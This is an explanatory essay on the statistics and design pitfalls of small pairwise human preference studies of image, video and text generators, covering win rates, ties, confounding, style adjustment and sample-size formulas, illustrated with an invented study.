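# How reliable are small human preference studies of generative models?

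## How pairwise human studies work and what they are used to claim

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or video from an input called a *prompt*. Researchers who build a new model usually want to show that its outputs are better than an older model's, but most prompts have no single correct output to check against. Many papers therefore include a small pairwise human preference study, in which the researchers give both models the same prompts, show the two outputs side by side to a few people, called *raters*, and count how often they prefer the new model's output. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, and found pairwise comparison in 22% of them.

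The main alternative to pairwise comparison is to have raters score each output on its own, say from 1 to 5. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) discusses both methods. Comparing is easier for raters, and their answers tend to be more consistent. But the result is only relative, because an image can win either because it is good or because the other image is poor. Partly for that reason, the paper's own protocol uses absolute scores. A model's win rate in a pairwise study therefore depends on the model it was compared with, and is higher against a weaker one.

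### From prompts to a win rate

Researchers begin a study by choosing prompts. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), a paper on an image generator, used 200 from PartiPrompts, a public collection for testing such models. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) drew 100 in equal parts from three collections. The chosen prompts have to represent the ones nobody tested, because the conclusions are meant to apply to those too.

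Each model then produces an output for each prompt. The same prompt can give a different image on every run, depending on a starting number called the seed. *FOCUS* (2025) fixed the seed at 0, which gave one image per method and prompt and prevented picking the best of several. *CSFlow* (2026) gave both models the same prompt and seed so that the two images showed roughly the same content. It also used a preliminary round to remove images with distorted elements or large geometric errors. That makes the remaining pairs easier to judge, but it limits the claim to images that came out well, so a model isn't penalized for failing more often.

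Raters choose between two outputs according to a *criterion*, the quality they are asked to judge. The *Panoptic* study told raters, "Choose the image that better satisfies the prompt while preserving overall visual quality." *FOCUS* asked raters which image rendered all the subjects of the prompt correctly, and told them to choose by visual preference if both did equally well. Careful studies hide which model made each output and randomise the order of the outputs or the side each appears on.

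One rater's judgment on one pair is a *vote*. Some studies force a choice, and others let the rater call a tie. A vote that is not a tie is a *decisive vote*. A model's *win rate* is the share of votes it wins, but studies differ in how they handle ties. The *Panoptic* study allowed none. *TRIG* (2026), which measures how realistic the textures in generated images look, counts a tie as half a win. *DeltaStyle* (Nishida, 2026) leaves ties out and reports the share of decisive votes. The same votes can give different win rates under different rules, so a win rate means little unless the paper states its rule.

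Nishida's study of DeltaStyle is a good example of the whole procedure. DeltaStyle restyles video, for instance to look like a Van Gogh painting. It saves time by running a slow model only on every sixth frame and applying that model's changes to the frames in between. Fifteen raters, recruited through the online platform Prolific, watched pairs of six-second clips side by side, in random left-right order. They could answer only after playback had finished. For each pair, they chose the better clip on style, temporal smoothness and preservation of the original content, or reported no visible difference. Each rater judged 32 pairs comparing DeltaStyle with four rival methods, giving 120 votes per criterion for each rival.

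One of those rivals was image warping, which stretches the finished keyframe to fit the later frames. On style, DeltaStyle's main method won 43 votes against it, lost 13 and tied 64. The paper reports this as a 77% win rate, which is correct for the 56 decisive votes, but the raters saw no difference in more than half of all votes.

Public "arenas" run the same kind of vote on a much larger scale. As *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes them, visitors choose between two anonymous models or declare a tie. The site then fits a rating *r* to each model, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)). A study in a paper uses a fixed set of prompts, a few competing models and often no more than a few dozen raters. It can address a narrower question than an arena can, but it collects far fewer votes.

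### The statistics in plain words

The count would have come out differently if the researchers had picked other prompts or raters. Statistical tests address how large a result chance alone could produce. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the usual setup, in which *p* is the probability that a decisive vote goes to the new model and the *preference margin*, δ, is the distance of *p* from 50%. Researchers can't observe *p* or δ directly, so they use a study's win rate to estimate *p*.

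The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test is designed to challenge. In a pairwise study it is normally *p* = 0.5, meaning that a decisive vote is as likely to go one way as the other.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Suppose ten decisive votes split eight to two. A fair coin tossed ten times comes out 8–2 or more lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, since the calculation assumes that it is. They also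 stress that the calculation depends on the other assumptions. For the ten votes, these include that each vote is independent of the rest, and that the researchers did not try several analyses and keep the one with the smallest p-value.

A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values consistent with the data. For the eight-to-two split, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so ten votes leave that rate very uncertain. Over many studies whose assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but this does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

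*Power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. With ten decisive votes, only a 9–1 or 10–0 split gives a p-value below 0.05. If a model's true win rate is 60% of decisive votes, about one such study in twenty will produce a significant result. The rest will show no significant difference, even though the models differ.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these concepts were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

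### What the automated metrics compute

Most papers also report *automated metrics*, scores that a computer produces without asking anyone. Five come up again and again.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers run a large set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, then measure the distance between the two sets using the mean and covariance of the network's features. A lower FID is better. Because FID is computed over whole sets of images, it can't show which of two images is better.

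CLIPScore works on single images. It uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and sentences into vectors, with matching pairs close together. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text's vector, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *CLIPScore* (2021) to judge captions, and image-generation researchers have since used it to check whether a picture fits its prompt.

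For text, BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human-written reference text, and penalizes outputs that are too short. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) doesn't require identical words. It uses a language model to represent each word, or piece of a word, as a vector that depends on its context, then averages how closely each vector matches the most similar one in the other text.

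An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, and some also accept images. *Generation Navigator* (2026) uses one to score every image, weighting visual quality at 30% and instruction following at 70%. It treats two images as tied when their scores differ by less than 0.3, and otherwise counts the higher-scoring image as the judge's preference.

Authors turn to people because each of these scores can miss what a person would notice. Otani and colleagues point out that resizing or compressing an image can change FID considerably while hardly changing how the image looks. CLIPScore can overrate a model that was trained to optimise the same CLIP similarity. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to the reference "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. Mei and colleagues consider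 automated metrics poor for long, open-ended text. The LLM judge in *Generation Navigator* matched human preferences on about 70% of decisive comparisons. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) gives the standard justification for human studies, which is that perceptual quality is subjective and automatic metrics correlate poorly with perceptual studies. Asking people is the most direct way to test a claim about how outputs look or read to people, though a particular small group may not answer reliably.

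### Three different claims

The simplest claim made from such a study is that the new model is better. *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) had participants choose among the outputs of four methods, and its own method received 53.2% of the votes. Two LLM judges also chose it most often. With only two models, the claim is that the true win rate among decisive votes is above 50%, on the stated criterion, for prompts of this kind in general. *FOCUS* used raters to check whether gains on automated metrics came with gains in human preference.

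Studies are also used to claim that a new model is *as good as* another, which is a useful claim when the new one is faster or cheaper. Nishida's raters split 48 to 49 on style, with 23 ties, between DeltaStyle's main method and FastBlend, a slower program that needs to see future frames. Nishida says that the two tie. *PREEN* (2026), a method that copies the colour style of one photograph onto another, reports that its "Vivid" setting "roughly ties" the more elaborate model it learned from, based on a win rate of 44.6% with a 95% interval from 36.2% to 53.3%. That interval includes 50%, but it also includes 37%, which would be a clear defeat. Lee points out that an inconclusive study is not evidence that two models are equal, because it may have had too few votes. Nishida applies the same caution elsewhere in the paper when comparing two DeltaStyle variants on automated metrics, where the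 lack of a supported difference "does not establish equivalence".

The strongest claim is that a metric is wrong, or at least irrelevant, when it disagrees with the raters. Nishida's main style metric scored image warping well above DeltaStyle's main method, but raters preferred DeltaStyle's method on style in 77% of decisive votes. Nishida's likely explanation is that the metric gives higher scores for more stylised texture, while people also object to stretched shapes. The paper therefore does not treat the metric as a substitute for human preference.

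This claim needs more support than the other two. The human result has to be sound, and the raters must also have judged what the metric is supposed to measure. In *PREEN*, the automated metrics ranked the default setting highest. Raters asked which photograph better matched the reference style preferred Vivid to the default 73.4% of the time. Raters asked which was more pleasing as a photograph in its own right favoured the default. A study that asked only one of these questions could have found that people agreed or disagreed with the metrics, depending on the question.

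### An invented study

In an invented but realistic example, a team compares its new image generator with an established baseline. It reports that raters "preferred our model 62.5% of the time", but its automated metric scores the baseline higher. The team concludes that its model is better and that the metric fails to capture what people value.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 |
| Raters per prompt | 3 |
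| Votes | 150 |
| Votes for the new model | 75 |
| Votes for the baseline | 45 |
| Ties | 30 |
| Decisive votes | 120 |
| Reported win rate | 75 / 120 = 62.5% |
| Automated metric | favours the baseline |

The paper gives no further details. A reader deciding whether to believe it would want to ask:

- What exactly did the raters have to judge, and is it the quality that the authors now claim for their model? Could something else, such as sharper colours, have drawn the votes?
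- Where did the 50 prompts come from? Are 50 prompts and 150 votes enough to detect a difference of the size one would expect, and would extra effort be better spent on more prompts or on more raters?
- Could the raters tell which image came from the new model, and did each model appear equally often on each side?
- Why does the 62.5% leave out the 30 ties, and what do those ties say about the two models?
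- How often did the three raters of a prompt agree, and what would it mean if they often did not?
- Do 150 votes on 50 prompts count as 150 separate pieces of evidence? Which test did the authors run, if any, and did they choose it before they saw the votes?
- Would a second team, with new prompts and new raters, get the same answer?
- What does the metric measure, and how often does it pick the better of two models as close as these?
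- Must one choose between the raters and the metric at all, or can the two be combined?

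## Deciding what the raters should judge

A team that claims its model produces more realistic images has to show that realism influenced the votes. But raters see the whole output and may respond to its colours, length or tone. A study suffers from *criterion confounding* when votes vary with something other than the criterion in the paper's claim. Papers often leave out details that would help readers spot this. Mei and colleagues found that 98% of the papers they read named the qualities people had judged, but only about half justified the choice, and only about half reported any guidelines for the raters.

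### How a model can win without being better

A simple formula shows the problem. As before, *p* is the probability that a decisive vote goes to the new model. The odds of a win are *p* / (1 − *p*), and suppose that their logarithm depends on two differences between the outputs:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × *q* + *c* × *s*

*q* is the difference in the claimed quality, such as realism, and *s* is the difference in something else, such as colour saturation. Both are positive when the new model has more of it. The weights *a* and *c* describe how strongly raters respond to each. A win rate estimates only the left-hand side, so a team that reads it as evidence of realism assumes that the last term is zero. Statisticians call saturation an *omitted variable* in this case.

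In the invented study, raters preferred the new model 75 to 45, and log(75/45) is about 0.51. Suppose they ignored realism, so that *a* = 0, while the new model's images were one unit more saturated and *c* was 0.51. The expected win rate would be 62.5%, which is what the team reported. The team could expect the same result even if the new model's images were less realistic. If they were one unit less realistic and still one unit more saturated, with *a* = 0.40 and *c* = 0.91, the sum would be −0.40 + 0.91 = 0.51.

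Saturation gives one model an advantage only if raters respond to it and that model's images are more or less saturated on average than the other's. If the averages are equal, differences within individual pairs add noise and pull the win rate towards 50%, but they favour neither model.

Collecting more votes would show more precisely how often people choose the new model's images, but not whether they choose them for realism. If the 120 decisive votes were independent, the 95% interval for the win rate would run from about 53% to 71%. With 12,000 votes and the same split, it would run from about 61.6% to 63.4%.

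### Tone, length and prior taste in text

Some researchers have measured these effects by changing the nuisance on purpose. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd raters, recruited online, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a subset themselves, 300 answers for each type of error, to estimate the true rates. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, they found:

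| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to crowd raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three groups in the opposite order from the researchers. Assertive answers contained the most errors, yet the crowd suspected them least. The researchers concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but bias would have to be very large to explain a gap of 22 percentage points. The instructions also told the crowd to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so the problem was not a vague question.

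These were error checks on single answers. A separate group rated the same answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation alone doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may seem more assertive.

Length influences raters in a similar way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying length, language mistakes and factual errors. They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Crowd raters compared the answers in pairs, and 20 raters with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 pairs.

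The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap means a higher expected score for the higher-rated side. The crowd's votes gave 1,025 points to answers of about 100 words with several major errors, and 970 to correct answers of about 50 words. That gap gives the long, wrong answers an expected score of about 58% against the short, correct ones, counting ties as half. The experts preferred the short, correct answers, which got 1,029 points to the long, wrong answers' 892, for an expected score of about 69%. The expert ratings are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons spread over twelve kinds of answer, but the difference is large.

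Raters may also judge by tastes that have little to do with the task. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) asked people to score news summaries without showing them the article. Raters from the same pool also scored the summaries with the article, for how well they covered its important content. Across twelve summarisation systems, the two sets of average scores correlated at 0.926, so seeing the article hardly changed how the raters ranked the systems.

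Both sets of scores also rose with summary length, with correlations of 0.833 without the article and 0.875 with it. A longer summary can cover more, so when raters had the article, some of that correlation may reflect better coverage. But length can't fully explain the scores. In a second comparison of four models, GPT-3 scored highest both with and without the article, though its summaries had the same average length as those of BART, an older model. GPT-3's summaries also included the fewest facts from the human-written reference summaries. This counts against GPT-3 less than it might seem to, because raters liked the reference summaries least.

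Developers can make confounding worse by training models on human preferences. If raters favour an assertive tone, training on their votes will tend to make models more assertive, which increases *s* in the formula. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality, though the models differed in other ways too. In April 2025 the operators of LMArena, a public arena for language models, said that Meta had entered a custom version of Llama 4 optimised for human preference and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced by Simon Willison).

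### How one judgment affects another

People find it hard to judge accuracy separately from overall quality, even when asked about each. This is a *halo effect*, where an overall impression colours a specific judgment. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some answers next to the wrong prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. They apparently expected to find more wrong with an answer once they had decided it was bad.

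A *carry-over effect* occurs when answering one question changes the answer to the next. In the same study, people who first completed a checklist of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who never saw the checklist.

The question raters are asked can change which answer wins. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 students pairs of answers to questions from online forums, one written by a forum user and one by a language model. On the same page, students chose which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. When the model wrote without any example to imitate, the majority picked the forum user's answer as more human in 93.3% of 134 pairs. The majority preferred the model's answer in 60.4% of the same pairs, so the two judgments favored different answers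 in more than half of them.

As in *PREEN*, the overall winner depends on which question a paper asks. Answering the first question may also have influenced the students' answers to the second. A student who has just decided that an answer looks human may endorse it to be consistent, in which case the true split between the questions is wider than the study found. Or the student may assume that two questions call for two different answers, in which case the true split is narrower. The researchers told students to treat the questions separately and randomised the order of the answers, but they acknowledge that neither step rules out this influence. Giving each question to a different random half of the students would have removed it.

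Video studies run the same risk. Nishida's raters answered all three questions for every pair of clips. If they disliked the stretched shapes that image warping produces, as Nishida suggests, some of their votes on style may have reflected how well the clips preserved content. That would weaken the case that the metric measured *style* wrongly, even though the raters' dislike was real.

### Separating the qualities of an image

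Papers on image generators commonly make claims about three qualities. Realism is how well an image could pass for a photograph of something that exists. Match to the prompt is whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. Aesthetic appeal is how much people like looking at it. An image can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a realistic image that matches its prompt perfectly can still be dull. Realism also hardly makes sense as a criterion when the prompt asks for a watercolour.

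Many studies nevertheless combine several qualities in one question. The *Panoptic* study's question covered both fit to the prompt and visual quality. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) told raters to judge images by how interesting, coherent and relevant to the prompt they were. Their test compared an image generator that received normal prompts with one that received the same words in scrambled order, and raters preferred the images from the normal prompts. Raters can detect such a large, deliberate difference in relevance even with a combined question. But with two good models, one might produce more relevant images and the other more interesting ones, and each rater would have to decide for themselves which quality matters more.

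*FOCUS* instead asked its raters to prioritize correct subjects over visual preference. This instruction is clearer, but a vote can still rest on either criterion. Unless raters record which one they used, readers can't tell whether the model won on correctness or visual preference.

The questions also need different displays. Raters need to see the prompt to judge the match, but they can judge realism without it, and hiding it removes one source of the halo effect. The person who wrote the prompt knows best what it meant, so they are well placed to judge the match. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, only people who write prompts have been able to vote in its video arena since it moved from the chat platform Discord to Arena's own site in early 2026.

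Researchers can easily overlook the effect of resolution. If one model produces larger images, raters may reward sharpness when asked about composition. Arena lists the 480p and 720p versions of the video model Grok Imagine separately, so readers can see which one received the votes. In a small study, researchers can resize both outputs to the same dimensions, but this hides a real advantage if higher resolution is part of what the new model offers.

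Hand-picking images can do even more damage. Suppose two models are equally good, the quality of their images varies at random, and raters always spot the better image. The team generates four images with its own model, shows the best one, and generates a single image with the baseline. Each of the five images is equally likely to be the best, so the team's model will win 80% of the time. Fixing the seed in advance, as *FOCUS* did, prevents this without extra work.

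### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct protection against carry-over is to give each group of raters one criterion. In the invented study, asking separate groups about realism, match and appeal would take 450 votes instead of 150. Separate groups don't remove the halo effect, because a rater asked only about accuracy still forms an overall impression of the answer.

Wu and Aji had the same raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language on one form, instead of giving each criterion to a separate group. The crowd raters still scored short answers with major errors almost as high for accuracy as short, correct ones, at 955 and 963 points. GPT-4 became a considerably better judge when it rated the three criteria, but it received each one in an independent request. The human raters saw all three together, so the result doesn't show whether separate groups would have improved their judgments.

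Concrete wording can leave raters less room to rely on a general impression. "Which image shows three red cups?" is harder to answer by taste than "Which image is better?" Liu and colleagues took this idea furthest by breaking each reference summary into single facts and asking raters only whether a given fact appeared in the new summary. This also raised agreement between raters. But the team spent more than 150 hours on the collection, on top of the crowd's work, and the method supports a narrower claim, since a summary can contain all the expected facts and still read terribly. Wording also can't make people do tedious work. In Hosking's experiment, the crowd workers failed to look up facts.

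Researchers can also make the outputs more alike before anyone votes, for instance by asking both language models for about 100 words. Raters then can't reward length, but the study tests the models under a limit that users may never set. Shortening long answers afterwards is worse, because it can remove the conclusion. A third option is to keep only pairs whose answers happen to be similar in length. This leaves the outputs intact but discards votes, and the remaining prompts may be unusual, such as those with short factual answers.

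Expert raters notice more, but they are slow and expensive. Wu and Aji's experts needed about two minutes per comparison and covered only 200 of 5,280 pairs. Answer length also influenced their ratings. When judging accuracy alone, they gave long answers without errors 1,180 points and short answers without errors 1,040. Expert judgment suits claims about accuracy but may be the wrong evidence for claims about what ordinary users enjoy.

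### Adjusting for style after the vote

If the votes are already in, researchers can measure the nuisance and include it in the analysis. For a study of two models, the formula becomes

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c* × *s*

where *b* is the log-odds of a win when the two outputs have the same length, saturation or whatever else *s* measures. Fitting this *regression* to the votes gives estimates of *b* and *c*. If *b* is clearly above zero, the new model wins even without the help of *s*.

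The idea is easiest to see by sorting the pairs into groups. Suppose that the invented team measures saturation in its images and finds the following:

| Pairs | Votes for the new model | Votes for the baseline | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's image clearly more saturated | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Similar saturation | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| All decisive votes | 75 | 45 | 62.5% |

The whole lead comes from the pairs in which the new image has stronger colours. This seriously weakens a claim about realism, but it doesn't prove that the models are equally realistic. The second row has only 60 votes, so its 95% interval runs from about 37% to 63%, which includes the original 62.5%. If the new model's images had been more saturated on every prompt, the second row would be empty, and a regression could estimate its result only by extrapolating to pairs that nobody saw.

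Public arenas have far more votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, added style terms to its rating model for the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. On hard prompts, the adjustment lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added terms for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

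The arena, now called Arena, has kept revising the method. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted ratings the default on its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began to count votes from conversations that started with a single model. In these conversations, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each of these biases to its text, vision, search and document ratings. It released the basic ranking method as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, in February 2026.

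A regression can only account for features that someone measured. Two answers with the same length and number of headers can still differ in charm or confidence. Chen and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and warn that positive sentiment may correlate with better answers. In that case, adjusting for sentiment could remove some real quality along with the style.

### When length is part of the quality

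People may prefer a longer answer because it explains more, and a polished image because they want polish. If the claim is that users prefer the new model, a vote for a longer answer is valid evidence.

If one model lists all the steps of a repair and another leaves out two, the first answer is better because of the same steps that make it longer. Comparing the two at equal length would remove the difference that users care about. Length here is a *mediator*, a step on the path from the model's ability to the rater's vote, and adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study. Adjusting for length is appropriate when the claim is about a quality that doesn't include it, such as accuracy, since extra words don't make a statement true.

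The invented team could therefore defend its 62.5% as a result about appeal, since people may like vivid colours, but it would have to give up the claim about realism. It can't choose between these readings after seeing the votes. If it chooses the main win rate in advance and publishes both the raw and adjusted rates, readers can see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

Some adjustments for length are openly policy choices. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a scoring scheme that doesn't penalize answers under 300 English words but requires longer ones to be preferred by one level just to tie. The penalty is based on the view that an emotionally intelligent answer should be brief, not on data about how readers behave. That view is reasonable for comforting a friend and less so for explaining a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues prefer to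 treat the length of a summary as a separate aspect of quality, since some users want more information and others want fewer words.

### From single votes to a preference between models

Even when raters judge the right quality, combining their answers requires assumptions about what they want. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examine these assumptions using utility theory, the branch of economics that describes preferences with numbers. They mainly criticize the practice of averaging ratings from 1 to 5.

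Averaging ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not see the steps as equal. Even if they do, the average can mislead because raters have to round. Suppose a rater judges quality anywhere between 0 and 5 and always rounds up to a whole number. The rater judges all of one model's outputs to be 2.1, so each gets a 3. Half of another model's outputs are 2.0 and half are 2.9, so they get 2s and 3s. The second model is better on average (2.45 against 2.1), but its mean rating is lower (2.5 against 3.0). Raters may also use different parts of the scale, and averaging then gives more weight to those who spread their scores widely.

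Pairwise votes avoid rounding and differences in how raters use a scale, but they don't record how strong each preference is. If a new model is slightly better on six prompts out of ten and produces something unusable on the other four, it wins 60% of the votes, though many people would still choose the baseline. A win rate above 50% shows that people prefer the model overall only if they care about how often it wins and not about how much worse its losing outputs are.

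Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters to compare two models directly. Each rater reads several outputs from both models and then estimates the percentage chance that one is the better writer. The researchers tested this method on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, with 90 raters who each saw five prompts. They expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model would come out about equal. The direct question produced all five results, while ratings from 1 to 5 produced only two.

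That is encouraging, though the expected results were assumptions, and one of them was that there would be no significant difference. The experiment also compared the new question with ratings, so it doesn't show that the question works better than pairwise votes. The new question requires many raters, because each provides only one estimate for each pair of models, and it measures how sure people are that one model is better, not how much better it is. For a small study with three raters, an easier safeguard is to report each model's win rate along with how often it fails badly.

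## How many prompts, raters and votes are needed

The number of votes needed depends mostly on how strongly raters prefer one model over the other. If they prefer one model 80% of the time, about two dozen votes will usually show it, but detecting a true win rate of 55% takes several hundred.

### A formula for independent votes

Suppose a study collects *n* independent, decisive votes, and the new model's true win rate is 50% plus the preference margin δ. When the true rate is near 50%, the typical distance between the observed and true win rates, called the *standard error*, is about 0.5/√*n*. With 100 votes, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

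At the 5% level, a result is significant if the observed win rate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. A study with 80% power has to pass that threshold four times out of five. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, the true win rate has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives

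*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) = 1.96 / δ²

The 1.96 on the right is 2.8²/4, and it matches the significance threshold only by coincidence. Lee uses the same formula with 90% power, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and gives 2.63/δ², about a third more votes.

| True win rate | Preference margin | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 784 | 1,051 |
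| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 15 points | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 20 points | 49 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The table counts only decisive votes, so if a fifth of all votes are ties, as in the invented study, a team needs 245 votes to get 196 decisive ones.

The number of votes, *n*, is often already fixed because the budget is small or the study is over. The same formula then gives the minimum detectable margin, which is 1.4/√*n* at 80% power.

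| Decisive votes | Minimum detectable margin | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.8 points | 70% |
| 100 | 14.0 points | 64% |
| 200 | 9.9 points | 60% |

The term "minimum detectable margin" can mislead, since a study sometimes detects smaller true differences. It can also miss larger ones than the term suggests. With 100 votes, a split of 61 to 39 is significant, but if the true win rate is 61%, a study of that size will miss the difference nearly half the time. The margin is most useful for interpreting a study that found no significant difference. If that study had 100 votes, the new model's true win rate could easily be 55% or 45%.

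### Why votes on the same prompt count for less

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but votes on the same prompt rarely are. If the new model draws a hand with seven fingers, all three raters who see that image will probably vote against it, so the second and third votes add little information about the models.

Let ρ be the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. It is 0 if they are no more alike than votes on different prompts, and 1 if they always match. Each vote has a variance σ². The variance of the sum of *m* votes on one prompt is the sum of their separate variances, *m*σ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of votes:

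*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent votes would have a variance of only *m*σ². The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of votes by it gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative.

The invented study has 120 decisive votes on 50 prompts, or 2.4 per prompt. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 1.4 × 0.3 = 1.42, so the 120 votes provide as much information as about 85 independent votes, or slightly fewer if some prompts have more decisive votes than others. The minimum detectable margin rises from 12.8 points to 15.2, so the study can reliably detect a true win rate of about 65% or more. The team's reported 62.5% may still be significant, but the study was likely to miss a difference of a size the team might reasonably have hoped for.

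The value ρ = 0.3 is an assumption, though not an extreme one. It means the new model's win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so raters clearly favour it on some prompts and clearly reject it on others. A team that records which prompt each vote was for can estimate ρ from its own data.

Correlation also limits how much adding raters can help. As the number of votes per prompt grows, the number of equivalent independent votes approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ. For 50 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 167. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power requires 196, so the invented team couldn't reach that power with 50 prompts, however many raters it hired.

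Lee reports that allowing for correlation within prompts changed standard errors by no more than a tenth of a percent in data from Chatbot Arena. But for any given pair of models, over 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote, and with one vote per prompt (*m* = 1) the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. The finding therefore doesn't apply to a study that collects three votes on each of 50 prompts.

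### More prompts or more votes per prompt

For a fixed number of votes, spreading them over more prompts makes the win rate more precise. With 150 decisive votes and ρ = 0.3, the options are:

| Prompts | Votes per prompt | Equivalent independent votes | Detectable true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 61% |
| 75 | 2 | 115 | 63% |
| 50 | 3 | 94 | 64% |
| 30 | 5 | 68 | 67% |
| 15 | 10 | 41 | 72% |

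Translation research supports this with real ratings. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators per document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and checked how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference in the first. For the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

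The same simulations also support pairwise comparison. Rankings became much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, because a harsh translator was then harsh to every system. In English–German, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would agree, compared with assigning translations freely. Pairwise studies have this advantage automatically. Riley and colleagues caution that their recommendations may apply less well to studies with non-expert raters.

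Research from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology appears to favor collecting more ratings per item over adding items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models scored against human labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. They fitted the simulation to five sets of real ratings, deliberately made one model slightly worse, and looked for the cheapest way to detect the difference. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items.

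But the best split depended on the score. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, one score measured how closely each model reproduced the full spread of human answers. The smallest design that worked for this score used 500 ratings in total, with 80 per item. Another score measured only how often a model matched the majority label, and its smallest design used 1,000 ratings in total, with one per item. More ratings per item generally did not help this second score.

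A win rate is closer to the second case because it averages all votes and doesn't measure how opinion divides on each prompt. The advice to use more than ten raters per item therefore doesn't apply to it. That advice would matter for a claim about how opinion divides, such as that almost nobody finds any of a model's images offensive.

Cost can still justify more than one vote per prompt. Suppose that adding a prompt costs *c* times as much as adding a vote. A standard result from survey statistics gives the most efficient number of votes per prompt as

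*m* = √(*c* × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

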